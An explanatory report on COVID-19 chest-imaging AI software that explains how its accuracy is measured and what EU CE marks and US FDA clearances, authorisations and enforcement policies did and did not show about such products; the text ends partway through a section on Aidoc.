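# Certified AI Imaging Tools for COVID-19 and the Evidence That They Worked

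## What COVID-19 imaging software was for and how its accuracy is measured

COVID-19 imaging software analyses chest X-rays or computed tomography (CT) scans for signs of the lung disease that the coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes. A CT scanner takes X-rays from many angles and assembles them into cross-sections. Most of these products rely on deep learning, in which a program adjusts its own settings until its answers match the labels developers have given to many example scans. Hospitals began using the products in 2020. They were legally medical devices, so companies needed official permission, or certification, to sell them. This could be a CE mark in the European Union, clearance or emergency authorisation in the United States, or approval in China or Japan. The evidence behind certification varied widely, in Europe partly with the device's risk class.

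Certification means that a company may sell the product for a stated purpose. Before using it, a hospital also needs to know whether it is accurate on the hospital's own scanners and patients, and whether using it helps anyone. A certified tool can be wrong half the time on a particular ward. Even an accurate tool can be useless if the laboratory result arrives before anyone acts on the software's output.

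### Why hospitals turned to chest scans

Laboratories diagnose COVID-19 by reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction (RT-PCR, or PCR), which copies the virus's genetic material from a nose or throat swab until there is enough to detect. In early 2020 many hospitals could not get enough of these tests, or could not get results fast enough. Results took at least 24 hours, according to Evidence4Health's plain-language research summary, *Update (16 May 2022) Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022). *CO-RADS* (Prokop, van Everdingen and colleagues, 2020) reports waits of hours or even days, with patients filling holding units until staff knew whether they belonged on a COVID-19 ward or an ordinary one. A CT scan, by comparison, takes minutes. PCR also missed infected patients, detecting between 42% and 83% of them in clinical practice, depending on how long they had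 had symptoms, how much virus they carried and how good the sample was.

Health authorities disagreed about using CT to diagnose COVID-19. *CT chest findings in patients infected with COVID-19* reports that China's National Health Commission made CT a diagnostic criterion in the fifth edition of its treatment programme and removed it in the sixth. Prokop and colleagues report that imaging was among the criteria again in the seventh. The American College of Radiology discouraged CT as a first test. The Fleischner Society, an international body of chest specialists, considered it useful when PCR tests were scarce or a patient was getting worse.

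In June 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) took a middle course in *Use of chest imaging in COVID-19*. For people with symptoms, it suggested no imaging for diagnosis if timely PCR results were available. It suggested imaging, alongside clinical and laboratory data, if PCR was unavailable, if results were late, or if a first test was negative but doctors still strongly suspected COVID-19. It said contacts without symptoms should have PCR and no scan. WHO also supported scans to help decide whether to admit patients with mild symptoms or send them home, whether to send sicker patients to a ward or to intensive care, and how to treat moderate or severe cases already in hospital. It advised against using a scan to decide on discharge once symptoms had gone.

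All of this advice was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence at best. Three recommendations, on contacts, mild cases and discharge, were based on expert opinion alone. The case for diagnosing by scan also depended on a shortage of PCR tests, so it weakened wherever laboratories caught up. A product bought in April 2020 to stand in for missing tests could lose its main purpose by the autumn.

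### What COVID-19 looks like on a scan

Radiologists use "opacity" for any area of the lung that blocks more X-rays than it should, whatever the cause (Bankier, 2024, *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*). The opacity most associated with COVID-19 is ground-glass opacity, a haze through which the vessels and airways remain visible. Consolidation is denser and hides them. A typical COVID-19 CT shows patches of ground glass, with or without consolidation, in several places in both lungs, close to the outer lining or to the fissures between the lobes. Later in the illness, fine lines may cross the haze in a pattern called crazy paving, and consolidation spreads.

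Chest X-rays show the same disease less clearly. In *Frequency and Distribution of Chest Radiographic Findings in Patients Positive for COVID-19* (2020), radiologists reviewed the X-rays of 64 patients admitted to four hospitals. They found consolidation in 47% and ground glass in 33%, often in the lower part of both lungs. The X-rays looked worst 10 to 12 days after symptoms began. The first X-ray was abnormal in 69% of these patients, while the first PCR was positive in 91%. That 91% is much higher than the 42–83% above, but the study included only patients with PCR-confirmed infections, so it left out anyone the test never detected.

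The Dutch Radiological Society devised the COVID-19 Reporting and Data System, or CO-RADS, to make CT reports comparable. Several software products later imitated it or were compared with it. CO-RADS grades suspicion of COVID-19 from 1 to 5 and keeps 0 and 6 for special cases. The examples for categories 2 to 4 come from the review *The role of chest imaging in the diagnosis, management, and monitoring*.

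| Category | Suspicion of COVID-19 in the lungs | What the radiologist sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not interpretable | Scan incomplete or too poor to grade |
| 1 | Very low | Normal lungs, or a clearly non-infectious finding such as emphysema |
| 2 | Low | Signs of another infection, such as lobar pneumonia or tuberculosis |
| 3 | Equivocal | Signs that fit COVID-19 and other conditions, such as fluid in the lungs |
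| 4 | High | Suspicious signs that overlap with, for example, drug-induced pneumonia |
| 5 | Very high | The typical pattern |
| 6 | Proven | PCR already positive |

Prokop and colleagues had eight readers grade 105 scans from emergency patients. Category 5 was very reliable, with one false positive in 286 readings. Readers agreed exactly in 68% of readings overall, but they agreed less on category 3, the middle of the scale, than on category 5. Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.31 for category 3 and 0.68 for category 5.

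### Why a scan can mislead

Ground glass appears whenever something partly fills or collapses the air sacs, thickens the tissue between them or increases the blood in them. *Differential diagnoses of acute ground-glass opacity in chest computed tomography* (Matos, Rosa and colleagues, 2021) shows it in influenza, measles, heart-related fluid, bleeding, vaping injury, bruising after a motorcycle accident and a man who had inhaled oil without noticing. The location of the ground glass can help distinguish some of these from COVID-19. Fluid from a failing heart tends to spare the edges of the lung, where COVID-19 tends to concentrate. Influenza is harder to distinguish because it can also produce ground glass there. Among 100 patients with ground glass from causes other than COVID-19 in *Diagnostic performance of chest CT in differentiating COVID-19 from other causes*, 36 had another viral pneumonia,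 15 of them influenza A.

The opposite error comes from infected people whose lungs look normal. Unlike PCR, which detects the virus, a scan shows damage, which may appear later or never. The WHO defines mild disease as illness without evidence of viral pneumonia. *Chest CT Findings in Coronavirus Disease-19 (COVID-19)* (2020) covered 121 patients in China, and 20 of the 36 scanned within two days of their first symptoms had a normal CT. The proportion is smaller among people ill enough to reach a large hospital. In *Commercial AI solutions in detecting COVID-19 pneumonia in chest CT*, Jungmann, Müller and colleagues (2021) found no signs in two of 50. Neither software nor a radiologist can detect a sign that is absent from the image, so a normal scan early in the illness can't rule out infection.

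### Four jobs under one name

Vendors and the press called all of this "COVID-19 AI", but the products did four different things.

Detection software indicates whether a scan shows COVID-19 or gives the probability that it does, much as a radiologist does with CO-RADS. It has to distinguish COVID-19 from healthy lungs and also from other pneumonias, which are far harder to tell apart from it.

Triage software flags suspicious scans or moves them up the reading list, and leaves the diagnosis to a clinician. It is useful mostly because it saves time. WHO uses "triage" to mean sending patients to a COVID-19 or non-COVID-19 ward, and a product's ability to reorder a radiologist's queue is not evidence that it can sort patients this way.

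Quantification software measures how much of the lung is abnormal. Radiologists had been estimating this by eye, using a score described in *Diagnostic imaging in COVID-19 pneumonia*. Each of the five lobes gets 0 for no involvement, 1 for up to 25%, 2 for up to 50%, 3 for up to 75% and 4 above that, for a total between 0 and 20. A lobe that is 26% affected and one that is 50% affected both score 2, but software that outlines each patch can report a more precise percentage. The calculation doesn't depend on the cause, so the software can measure abnormalities from influenza just as readily.

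Prediction software estimates whether a patient will deteriorate, such as whether they will need a ventilator or die, often by combining the scan with age and blood results. These estimates are relevant to WHO's questions about admission and intensive care.

Testers check detection against PCR results, quantification against outlines drawn by radiologists, and prediction against what later happened to the patients. Each test covers only its own task, so good agreement with radiologists' outlines is not evidence that a program can diagnose COVID-19.

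### Measuring accuracy

An accuracy study needs a reference standard, the method that the researchers treat as the truth. For detection this is usually PCR. Comparing the software with it sorts every patient into one of four groups: infected and flagged (true positives, TP), infected and missed (false negatives, FN), uninfected and flagged (false positives, FP), uninfected and left alone (true negatives, TN). Two measures follow directly:

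- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of infected patients whom the software flags.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of uninfected patients whom it leaves unflagged.

The Cochrane review *Thoracic imaging tests for the diagnosis of COVID-19* (2022) pooled 69 studies of CT in people with suspected COVID-19 and found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 78.3%. For X-ray, both were about 73%. In people without symptoms, CT sensitivity fell to 55.7%. CT specificity ranged from 10% to 99% across individual studies, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias from the reference standard to be high or unclear in 65% of all the studies they included.

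Most software produces a score and flags scans that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more infected patients but raises more false alarms. Likewise, a hospital that treats CO-RADS category 3 and above as positive will have higher sensitivity and lower specificity than one that starts at 4. Sensitivity therefore means very little without specificity, because a program that flags everyone has 100% sensitivity.

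The area under the curve (AUC) summarises a program's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen infected patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen uninfected one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. It is useful for comparing programs, but it doesn't measure how a product performs at the one threshold its maker has set, which is the one the hospital will use.

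Doctors looking at a flag want to know something else, namely how likely this patient is to be infected. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), TP / (TP + FP). Its counterpart, the negative predictive value (NPV), is TN / (TN + FN), the share of unflagged patients who really are uninfected. Both depend on prevalence, the share of the tested patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

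NPV = [specificity × (1 − prevalence)] / [specificity × (1 − prevalence) + (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence]

A hypothetical program with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity analyzes images from 1,000 patients at the height of a wave and another 1,000 in a quiet month.

| | 500 infected | 50 infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Infected, missed | 50 | 5 |
| Uninfected, flagged | 100 | 190 |
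| Uninfected, not flagged | 400 | 760 |
| PPV | 450 of 550 = 82% | 45 of 235 = 19% |
| NPV | 400 of 450 = 89% | 760 of 765 = 99% |

The program is the same in both columns, but four in five of its flags are correct during the wave and only one in five in the quiet month. This matters to anyone reading a brochure, because the studies were mostly done in groups where infection was common. Half the participants in Cochrane's CT studies had COVID-19. When Jungmann and colleagues tested four commercial tools on a set of scans in which one in ten patients was infected, PPV was between 19% and 25%.

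Specificity is calculated only from uninfected patients, so it does not drop just because infected patients become rarer, although they also expected it to. It does depend on what other conditions the uninfected patients have. A hospital in an influenza season, or one with many heart-failure patients, sees more people with ground glass from other causes, so the software's specificity will be lower there than in a study where most of the uninfected had healthy lungs.

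Errors in the reference standard affect all of these numbers. In the wave example, with 500 infected patients, if PCR misses 100 of them at random, the study counts those 100 as uninfected. The program correctly flags 90 of them, but each is recorded as a false alarm. Measured specificity drops from 80% to 68% (410 of 600), though the program has not changed.

Researchers can add a clinical diagnosis to PCR in the reference standard. On the same scans, CO-RADS had an AUC of 0.91 against PCR and 0.95 against clinical diagnosis. The higher figure is not necessarily more accurate, because doctors who have seen the CT may rely on it when they make the diagnosis, and the scan is then partly being tested against itself. This is a good reason to exclude studies with imaging in the reference standard, as the Cochrane reviewers did. The European Society of Radiology (ESR), in a commentary on the Jungmann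 test, repeats a question for buyers to ask before adopting any such software: "How has performance been evaluated?" For a COVID-19 product, a usable answer gives the reference standard, the threshold, the share of test patients who were infected, and the illnesses the other patients had.

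## Reading a European CE mark

A CE mark on imaging software is the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets EU law. For some products, an outside organisation has to check the evidence before the manufacturer may apply the mark. For others, the manufacturer can apply it without an outside check. A hospital choosing COVID-19 software in 2020 could come across both kinds, and both carried the letters CE.

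The outside organisation is a notified body, a private organisation that an EU country designates to check medium- and high-risk devices. The manufacturer chooses and pays it. As of October 2025, there were 51 notified bodies under the current rules, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive. If a notified body was involved, its four-digit number appears beside the CE mark, and anyone can look up the number in NANDO, the European Commission's list of notified bodies. If software has no number beside its mark, the only assurance comes from the manufacturer.

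Two laws matter for products from 2020 and 2021. The older is the Medical Device Directive (93/42/EEC) of 1993. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation or MDR, replaced it, but not until May 2021. Both laws sort devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the declaration of conformity, a signed document that names the law and, under the MDR, also the class and any notified-body certificate. The usual routes for software are these:

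| Class | Number beside the mark | What happened before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | No | The manufacturer compiled a technical file and declared compliance itself |
| IIa | Yes | A notified body audited the quality system and read a sample of technical files, at least one per category of device |
| IIb | Yes | The same, with at least one file from each narrower group of devices |
| III | Yes | A notified body also read the technical file of this particular product |

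A class IIa or IIb product can therefore carry the number even if the notified body sampled a related product and has not opened this one's file. It is worth asking the manufacturer which file the notified body read, and for which software version.

A CE mark covers only the intended purpose, which is the use, users and patients that the manufacturer states in the label, instructions and sales material. The European Commission's guidance on medical software bases a program's classification solely on this purpose, wherever the program runs. A CE mark for measuring how much of a lung is abnormal does not cover diagnosing COVID-19, even if a salesperson suggests it does.

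### Class I software under the old directive

Legislators wrote the directive with hardware in mind. It put diagnostic equipment in class IIa if it allowed "direct diagnosis", and most other powered devices, including software, in class I. A manufacturer could argue that its program belonged in class I because it only assisted a radiologist, who made the diagnosis.

The directive still required the manufacturer of a class I device to have a technical file with a clinical evaluation. But nobody outside the company had to read that file before the product went on sale, although national authorities could demand it later. A buyer therefore can't tell from the mark on a class I tool from 2020 whether the clinical evaluation was careful or a few pages of literature.

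### How Rule 11 changed the classes

Rule 11 of the MDR classifies software, and the German regulatory site Lexaris reproduces its text. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. The rule classifies some monitoring software separately, and all other software is class I.

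Very little medical software remains in class I. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical-device rules, reads the official guidance as the feared end of class I software, because manufacturers must consider the diagnosis-and-treatment clause for every medical program. Where two rules apply, the higher class applies. In an example the institute repeats from the guidance, a program that controls an infrared scanner and also searches its images for melanoma is class III, although the scanner is only class IIa.

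Detection, quantification and prediction software for COVID-19 all give doctors information used in diagnosis or treatment, so each would need at least class IIa. The same applies to triage software. Annalise Enterprise CXR, which analyses chest X-rays so that a hospital can reorder its reading list, appeared as class IIb in a 2023 listing. Class IIb also seems right for a program that helps decide whether a patient goes to a COVID-19 ward, since a wrong answer can expose other patients to the virus or delay oxygen treatment. The choice between IIa and IIb starts with the manufacturer's description of the product, which the notified body can dispute.

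### The postponement, the transition periods and the derogations

The MDR became law in May 2017 and was due to apply from 26 May 2020. In April 2020 Parliament and the Council postponed it to 26 May 2021 so that hospitals, authorities and manufacturers could concentrate on the pandemic. As companies brought out COVID-19 software, a manufacturer could therefore still put a new program on the market as class I by its own declaration for another year.

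Legislators extended the transition rules in 2023, so a product can keep its old status in the European Union until 31 December 2028 if it was class I under the directive, its declaration predates 26 May 2021, and the MDR would now require a notified body to assess it. The same deadline applies to products with directive certificates in class IIa and most of those in class IIb. Class III devices and most class IIb implants have until the end of 2027.

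The extension applies only if the manufacturer applied to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and signed an agreement with it by 26 September 2024, and the product does not change significantly in design or intended purpose. The last condition matters for deep-learning software because companies often retrain and extend it. A company that adds COVID-19 detection to an older lung program has changed the program's intended purpose, and the new version needs an MDR certificate. Under the extension, a COVID-19 tool with a 2020 declaration may still be legally on sale in December 2026 before any notified body has finished checking it. A hospital that owns such a tool can ask for the notified body's letter confirming the application and the agreement.

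Some products reached hospitals without completing the CE procedure. Article 59 of the MDR allows a national authority to permit a specific device in its own country when using it is in the interest of public health or patient safety. This permission, called a derogation, is valid only in that country unless the Commission extends it to the whole EU for a limited time. Legislators brought Article 59 forward to 24 April 2020, before the rest of the MDR applied, and the directive already gave countries a similar power. A vendor relying on a derogation should be able to show the authority's decision, including its end date and any conditions.

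### icolung and Veye Chest

*Regulatory information*, a page from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), lists three programs for chest CT, and their entries differ greatly.

| Product (manufacturer) | Task | Class | Date | Outside check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veolity (MeVis) | Lung nodules | IIa | May 2014 | Notified body |
| icolung (icometrix) | Quantifying COVID-19 abnormalities | I | May 2020 | None required |
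| Veye Chest (Aidence) | Lung nodules | IIb, under the MDR | October 2020 | Notified body |

Aidence's Veye Chest software finds lung nodules, classifies them and tracks their growth. A nodule is a small round spot that may be an early cancer. According to Med-Tech News, Aidence obtained its MDR certificate before the law required it to, and Leon Doorn, speaking for the company as its head of regulatory compliance, presented the certificate as a sign that such software needs high-level evidence before clinical use.

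Icometrix got its CE mark five months earlier by declaring compliance itself. The two products were regulated differently partly because they do different jobs. A missed nodule can leave a cancer untreated and a false alarm can lead to a biopsy, which points to class IIb. The law accounts for the rest of the difference. Under Rule 11, software that shows a doctor how much of a COVID-19 patient's lung is affected would be at least class IIa, because the figure can influence treatment. The same program would have needed a notified body if icometrix had first sold it in June 2021.

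The difference in class doesn't mean icolung is less accurate than Veye Chest. A device's class reflects how much harm a wrong answer could do, and so how much outside checking the law requires. A higher class doesn't prevent faults. NICE's page also lists a safety notice for Veye Chest about a software bug that version 2.6.0 introduced and Aidence then fixed. The notice's reference number dates from 2019, before the MDR certificate.

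### What the manufacturer has to prove

Both laws require a clinical evaluation, which the MDR describes in more detail. The manufacturer first writes a plan stating the intended purpose, the patients, the expected benefits and how those benefits will be measured. It then collects the existing clinical data, judges their quality, fills the gaps with new studies and draws a conclusion about safety and performance. In March 2020, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of the EU's national regulators, issued guidance on what the data must establish for software. A program that measures opacity on CT to help doctors decide which COVID-19 patients to admit would be evaluated as follows.

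1. **Valid clinical association.** The manufacturer shows that the thing the program reports is connected with the patient's condition. Here that means showing that patients with more of the lung affected tend to become more seriously ill. Published research may be enough, and nobody has to run the program at this stage.
2. **Technical performance.** The manufacturer shows that the program turns a scan into the right output, accurately and repeatably. It might compare the program's outlines with those of radiologists, on scans from different machines and at different slice thicknesses. If two scans of the same patient an hour apart give 20% and 35%, the program fails here, however strong the research behind the first step.
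3. **Clinical performance.** The manufacturer shows that the output is clinically useful for the stated purpose in the stated patients. For this program the test is whether the measured percentage separates patients who later need oxygen from those who recover at home. For a detection tool it would be sensitivity and specificity against a reference standard such as PCR.

A manufacturer can also use data from an equivalent device already on the market. The MDR limits this to devices that are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent, and the technical comparison includes their software algorithms. Two neural networks trained on different scans may behave quite differently on the same patient, so an AI company's claim of equivalence deserves close scrutiny.

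The MDR generally requires a new clinical investigation only for class III and implantable devices. Manufacturers of class IIa or IIb software can usually test it on stored scans from patients whose outcomes are known. These tests are fast and cheap and can be good evidence of accuracy, but they don't show how doctors respond to the program's output.

After the product goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep the evaluation current through post-market clinical follow-up, which means collecting data from use and looking for errors, new risks and use outside the intended purpose. It must update a safety report at least once a year for class IIb devices and at least every two years for class IIa devices. Class I devices need only a simpler report, which authorities can see on request. Follow-up is especially important for COVID-19 tools because a program that a company tested on unvaccinated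 patients in the spring of 2020 was used two years later on patients many of whom had been vaccinated or previously infected. A buyer can ask for the latest follow-up results and check the dates of the patients in them.

### Why accuracy can count as clinical benefit

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) defines clinical benefit more broadly than patients doing better because someone used a tool. Article 2 includes positive effects on patient management, on public health, and on a person's health, measured by outcomes that matter to patients, "including outcome(s) related to diagnosis". Under this wording, a correctly identified pneumonia can itself be the outcome. Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a tool identifies it, so a good accuracy study can satisfy the law without any evidence on deaths, length of stay or time to treatment.

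There is a reasonable argument for judging imaging software by its accuracy rather than by what happens to patients. A scan does not treat the disease, and what happens to the patient afterwards depends on whether the hospital has a bed, a drug or a ventilator. It would be odd to refuse a CE mark to an accurate program because treatment was poor. Legislators took the same view of blood and swab tests, which have a separate EU regulation. In its preamble, they described the benefit of these tests as providing accurate medical information.

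Even an accurate flag helps nobody if the PCR result arrives first. The legal definition of clinical benefit requires a positive effect, and the manufacturer has to justify its level of evidence, so a notified body could in principle question whether accuracy is enough. But no notified body reviewed class I products before sale. A buyer who reads "proven clinical benefit" in a European brochure should therefore find out which outcome the company measured.

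### What outsiders can see

Only the manufacturer and the notified body see most of the evidence behind a CE mark. The MDR requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and commercially confidential information unless the public interest calls for disclosure. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implantable and class III devices, which excludes radiology software in classes I, IIa and IIb. The remaining public sources are the EU's device database (EUDAMED), the company's website and any articles its researchers have published.

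Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) measured how much public information was available about CE-marked AI products for radiology in *A trustworthy AI reality-check*. They assessed all 14 class IIb products listed under the MDR in January 2023 on AI for Radiology, a catalogue run by Radboud university medical center in the Netherlands. They searched vendor websites, EUDAMED and open-access articles with a company co-author, and used what they found to answer 55 questions about each product. Full information earned one point and partial information half a point. Scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9% of the maximum, with a median of 29.1%.

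| Publicly available, at least in part | Products out of 14 |
|---|---|
| What the program takes in and puts out | 14 |
| Performance results | 10 |
| Comparison with a human expert | 8 |
| Where the training data came from | 5 |
| Performance compared between sites | 4 |
| Scanner makes in the training data | 2 |
| How the company monitors for bias | 0 |

The four products without a published article scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. SenseCare Lung Pro, which detects nodules and pneumonia on CT and so comes closest to a COVID-19 tool, scored lowest of all. Aidence's nodule software, Veye Lung Nodule, did have a published article, which called for further research because the program had been evaluated at only one site and with one scanner. Aidence also makes the product whose certificate was supposed to demonstrate high-level evidence, and the two products are in the same class. The notified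 body may well have seen more evidence than was published.

Only four of the 14 products were in EUDAMED, and their entries contained little. The entry for SenseCare Chest DR Pro listed a clinical investigation in China with a reference code but no results. Public lists can differ even on a product's class. The Radboud catalogue listed Transpara, a program for mammograms, as class IIb under the MDR, while EUDAMED listed it as class IIa under the old directive.

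One researcher scored all the products in the study, spent at most ten minutes on each website and counted only public information, so the scores don't measure what companies give to hospitals or authorities. They don't measure accuracy either, and a candid company with a mediocre product would score well. Registration in EUDAMED was also voluntary in 2023. The Commission has since made the database's first modules, including device registration, compulsory from May 2026, so more products should appear there, but Fehr and colleagues point out that it had no fields for algorithms or training data. Notified bodies still wanted better access in 2026, when a trade group asked the authorities to open the database to them, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

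A tool with no public evidence may still have evidence behind it, but the buyer has to ask for it. A hospital can make access to the clinical evaluation report a condition of purchase, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.

### The rules in December 2026

Two changes are under way, one to the MDR and one to the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) links the current device rules to uncertainty for companies and delays before patients get new devices. On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision to simplify the rules. As of June 2026, member states had welcomed the proposal but not yet agreed a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report*. Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December, largely keeping the Commission's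 proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The MDR applies as it stands until Parliament and the Council agree on a final version.

For imaging software, the most important proposed change is to Rule 11, which the Commission wants to rewrite so that some programs fall into a lower class. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned on the day of the committee vote that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from those checks, but that doesn't make the warning wrong. A program that dropped from class IIa to class I would be sold without anyone outside the company reading its file first, as icolung was in 2020.

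The AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, medical software is high-risk if it needs a notified body under the MDR, as nearly all diagnostic imaging AI does. Manufacturers will have to manage the quality of their training data, log the system's operation, provide for human oversight and meet requirements on accuracy and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, which would give hospitals some of the information that Fehr and colleagues could not find. That information might not reach the public, because the Act does not require medical devices to be registered in the EU database of high-risk systems.

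These duties were due to apply in August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS sets out. Industry associations had asked legislators to handle AI requirements through the device rules alone. Legislators declined, but gave the Commission power to limit AI Act duties where device law already protects patients equally well. The proposed MDR revision would come much closer to the industry's request by making the device rules the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

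The AI Act's high-risk duties apply only to devices that need a notified body, so a program that moved down to class I would avoid both that outside check and the duties. Existing COVID-19 tools may avoid the duties even without moving down, because the Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A 2020 program that obtains its MDR certificate in time and then stays as it is could therefore remain on sale without ever meeting the high-risk duties.

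## Reading a US claim of clearance or permission

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most imaging software before a company may sell it. Under the ordinary rules, a vendor could not have launched a COVID-19 program there on its own declaration, as icometrix did in Europe. In April 2020 the FDA relaxed those rules for the pandemic. Vendors then began marketing software to hospitals for COVID-19 that the FDA had reviewed for a different disease. Trade reports often implied that the FDA had reviewed the COVID-19 use too.

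### What each FDA status means

The FDA also sorts devices into classes I to III, but its rules differ from Europe's. A type of device that was not on sale before 28 May 1976 starts in class III, the strictest, and needs premarket approval unless the FDA moves it to a lower class or finds it equivalent to a lower-class device. For premarket approval, the company must show that the device itself is safe and effective. Very little radiology AI takes this route, so "FDA-approved" in a brochure is usually the wrong term.

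Most radiology software goes through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on the market, called the predicate. If the FDA agrees, it clears the product.

A company with no suitable predicate can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA then decides whether its general rules, plus requirements written for that type of device (special controls), give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. The FDA classified radiological triage software as a class II device this way on 13 February 2018 (FDA, 2020). Other companies could then use the first product as a predicate in their own 510(k) submissions.

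An emergency use authorisation (EUA) needs less evidence. The FDA may issue one during a declared emergency if it is reasonable to believe that a device may be effective, the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available.

Under an enforcement policy, the FDA announces that it won't object if companies skip certain requirements. According to NIH's *FDA's Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2024), covered companies don't need advance approval but should still follow testing standards and manage quality. The FDA has not examined the individual products sold under such a policy.

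| Status | What the FDA reviews before sale | What a buyer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | Evidence on the device itself | Approval order |
| 510(k) clearance | Comparison with a predicate, with test results where special controls require them | Clearance letter and number |
| De Novo classification | Evidence on a new type of device | Classification order |
| Emergency use authorisation | Evidence that the device may be effective | Letter of authorisation and instructions for use |
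| Enforcement policy | Nothing | The clearance for the unmodified product, and the vendor's own tests of the change |

### What triage software has to prove

The special controls for triage software are in section 892.2080 of the FDA's regulations. The text in the Federal Register (2020) requires a company to do the following:

- describe the algorithm, its limitations and its effect on patient care;
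- specify in advance the test data and methods for assessing whether triage is effective, for example whether named clinicians review flagged scans sooner;
- test on enough patients from each important subgroup, such as those with associated diseases or scans from different machines, to estimate performance in each;
- test the software on its own, without a reader;
- publish the results in the labelling, with their statistical uncertainty and the situations in which the software may fail.

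These requirements are demanding for a COVID-19 tool. A proper test set would need many patients with influenza and many with heart failure, as well as healthy people.

The rule does not require evidence that patients did better. *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*, by the consultancy Innolitics, lists the usual measures as sensitivity, specificity and time to notification, which is how quickly the program raises a flag. A quick flag does not help the patient if nobody opens the scan for another two hours. Makers of image analysers, which mark suspicious spots for the radiologist, must instead show the FDA that readers perform better with the software than without it.

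Neither set of controls requires data collected after a device is sold. When a commenter asked the FDA to add such a requirement for image analysers, it refused, citing nearly 20 years of regulating these products without post-market studies and ten years without a medical device report about them. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a radiologist who overrules a wrong mark has little reason to report it. The FDA can still order surveillance of a class II device under certain conditions. European law, by contrast, requires continuing follow-up.

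### What "substantially equivalent" shows

To be substantially equivalent, a product must have the same intended use as its predicate and be as safe and effective. Its technology must be similar, or differ only in ways that raise no new kinds of safety question. This comparison doesn't show that either product improved anyone's care, and the predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older product. For triage software, the special controls also require test results, so a clearance is better evidence than the phrase "substantially equivalent" suggests.

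Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports that the FDA took the position in an April 2026 decision letter that equivalence between one device and one predicate doesn't show that the manufacturer's methods will suit its next device. Much of the work for one disease, including the choice of test patients and reference standard, may not carry over to another.

The letter also gives some evidence that the review catches problems. The FDA looked back at all the products it had cleared over several years in one category of computer-aided detection or diagnosis software. It had put each submission on hold, partly because of deficiencies in the performance tests or their results, even though many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product of this kind. Products sold under an enforcement policy do not go through this review.

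### The April 2020 imaging policy

The FDA issued its enforcement policy for imaging systems on 23 April 2020, without prior public comment and for the duration of the public health emergency. Most of it concerned hardware changes, such as making a fixed X-ray machine mobile. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) quotes the FDA as saying it would not object to "limited modifications to the indications or functionality" of image-analysis software that met urgent COVID-19 needs without creating undue risk. A company could make such a change without a new 510(k).

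AuntMinnie's *FDA relaxes rules on imaging modifications for COVID-19* lists the FDA's examples of changes that the relaxed rules did and did not cover. These examples match the four jobs of COVID-19 software fairly closely.

| Job | Change the FDA tolerated | Change the FDA considered an undue risk |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Helping to identify non-specific findings associated with COVID-19, such as ground glass | Distinguishing COVID-19 from other lung diseases |
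| Triage | None listed | Presenting the software as able to triage COVID-19 on its own |
| Quantification | Segmenting and measuring the lungs; monitoring patients and their response to therapy by measurements | None listed |
| Prediction | None listed | Predicting outcome or response to treatment |

A tolerated product could therefore mark ground-glass opacities, but its maker could not sell it as a way to tell whether COVID-19 was the cause, which many buyers wanted to know.

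*Navigating FDA's Wave of Enforcement Discretion Policies*, by the law firm Manatt, explains that the policy covered only products the FDA had already cleared or approved. The FDA also recommended that companies validate and document their changes and label products so that users could understand them, but it did not check before sale whether companies had done so. Manatt, which had discussed the policies with the agency, wrote that the FDA intended companies to go ahead without notifying it. The firm advised clients to seek clearance anyway, since the policy would end.

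### Aidoc, CuraCloud and RADLogics

Aidoc, a maker of radiology AI, announced a COVID-19 algorithm for CT in the spring of 2020. AuntMinnie's *FDA OKs use of Aidoc AI software for COVID-19* reported that the FDA "has permitted" its use to detect incidental signs of COVID-19 and prioritise those cases. In its own announcement, Aidoc wrote that it would market the algorithm under the enforcement policy and that the product "is not cleared or approved."

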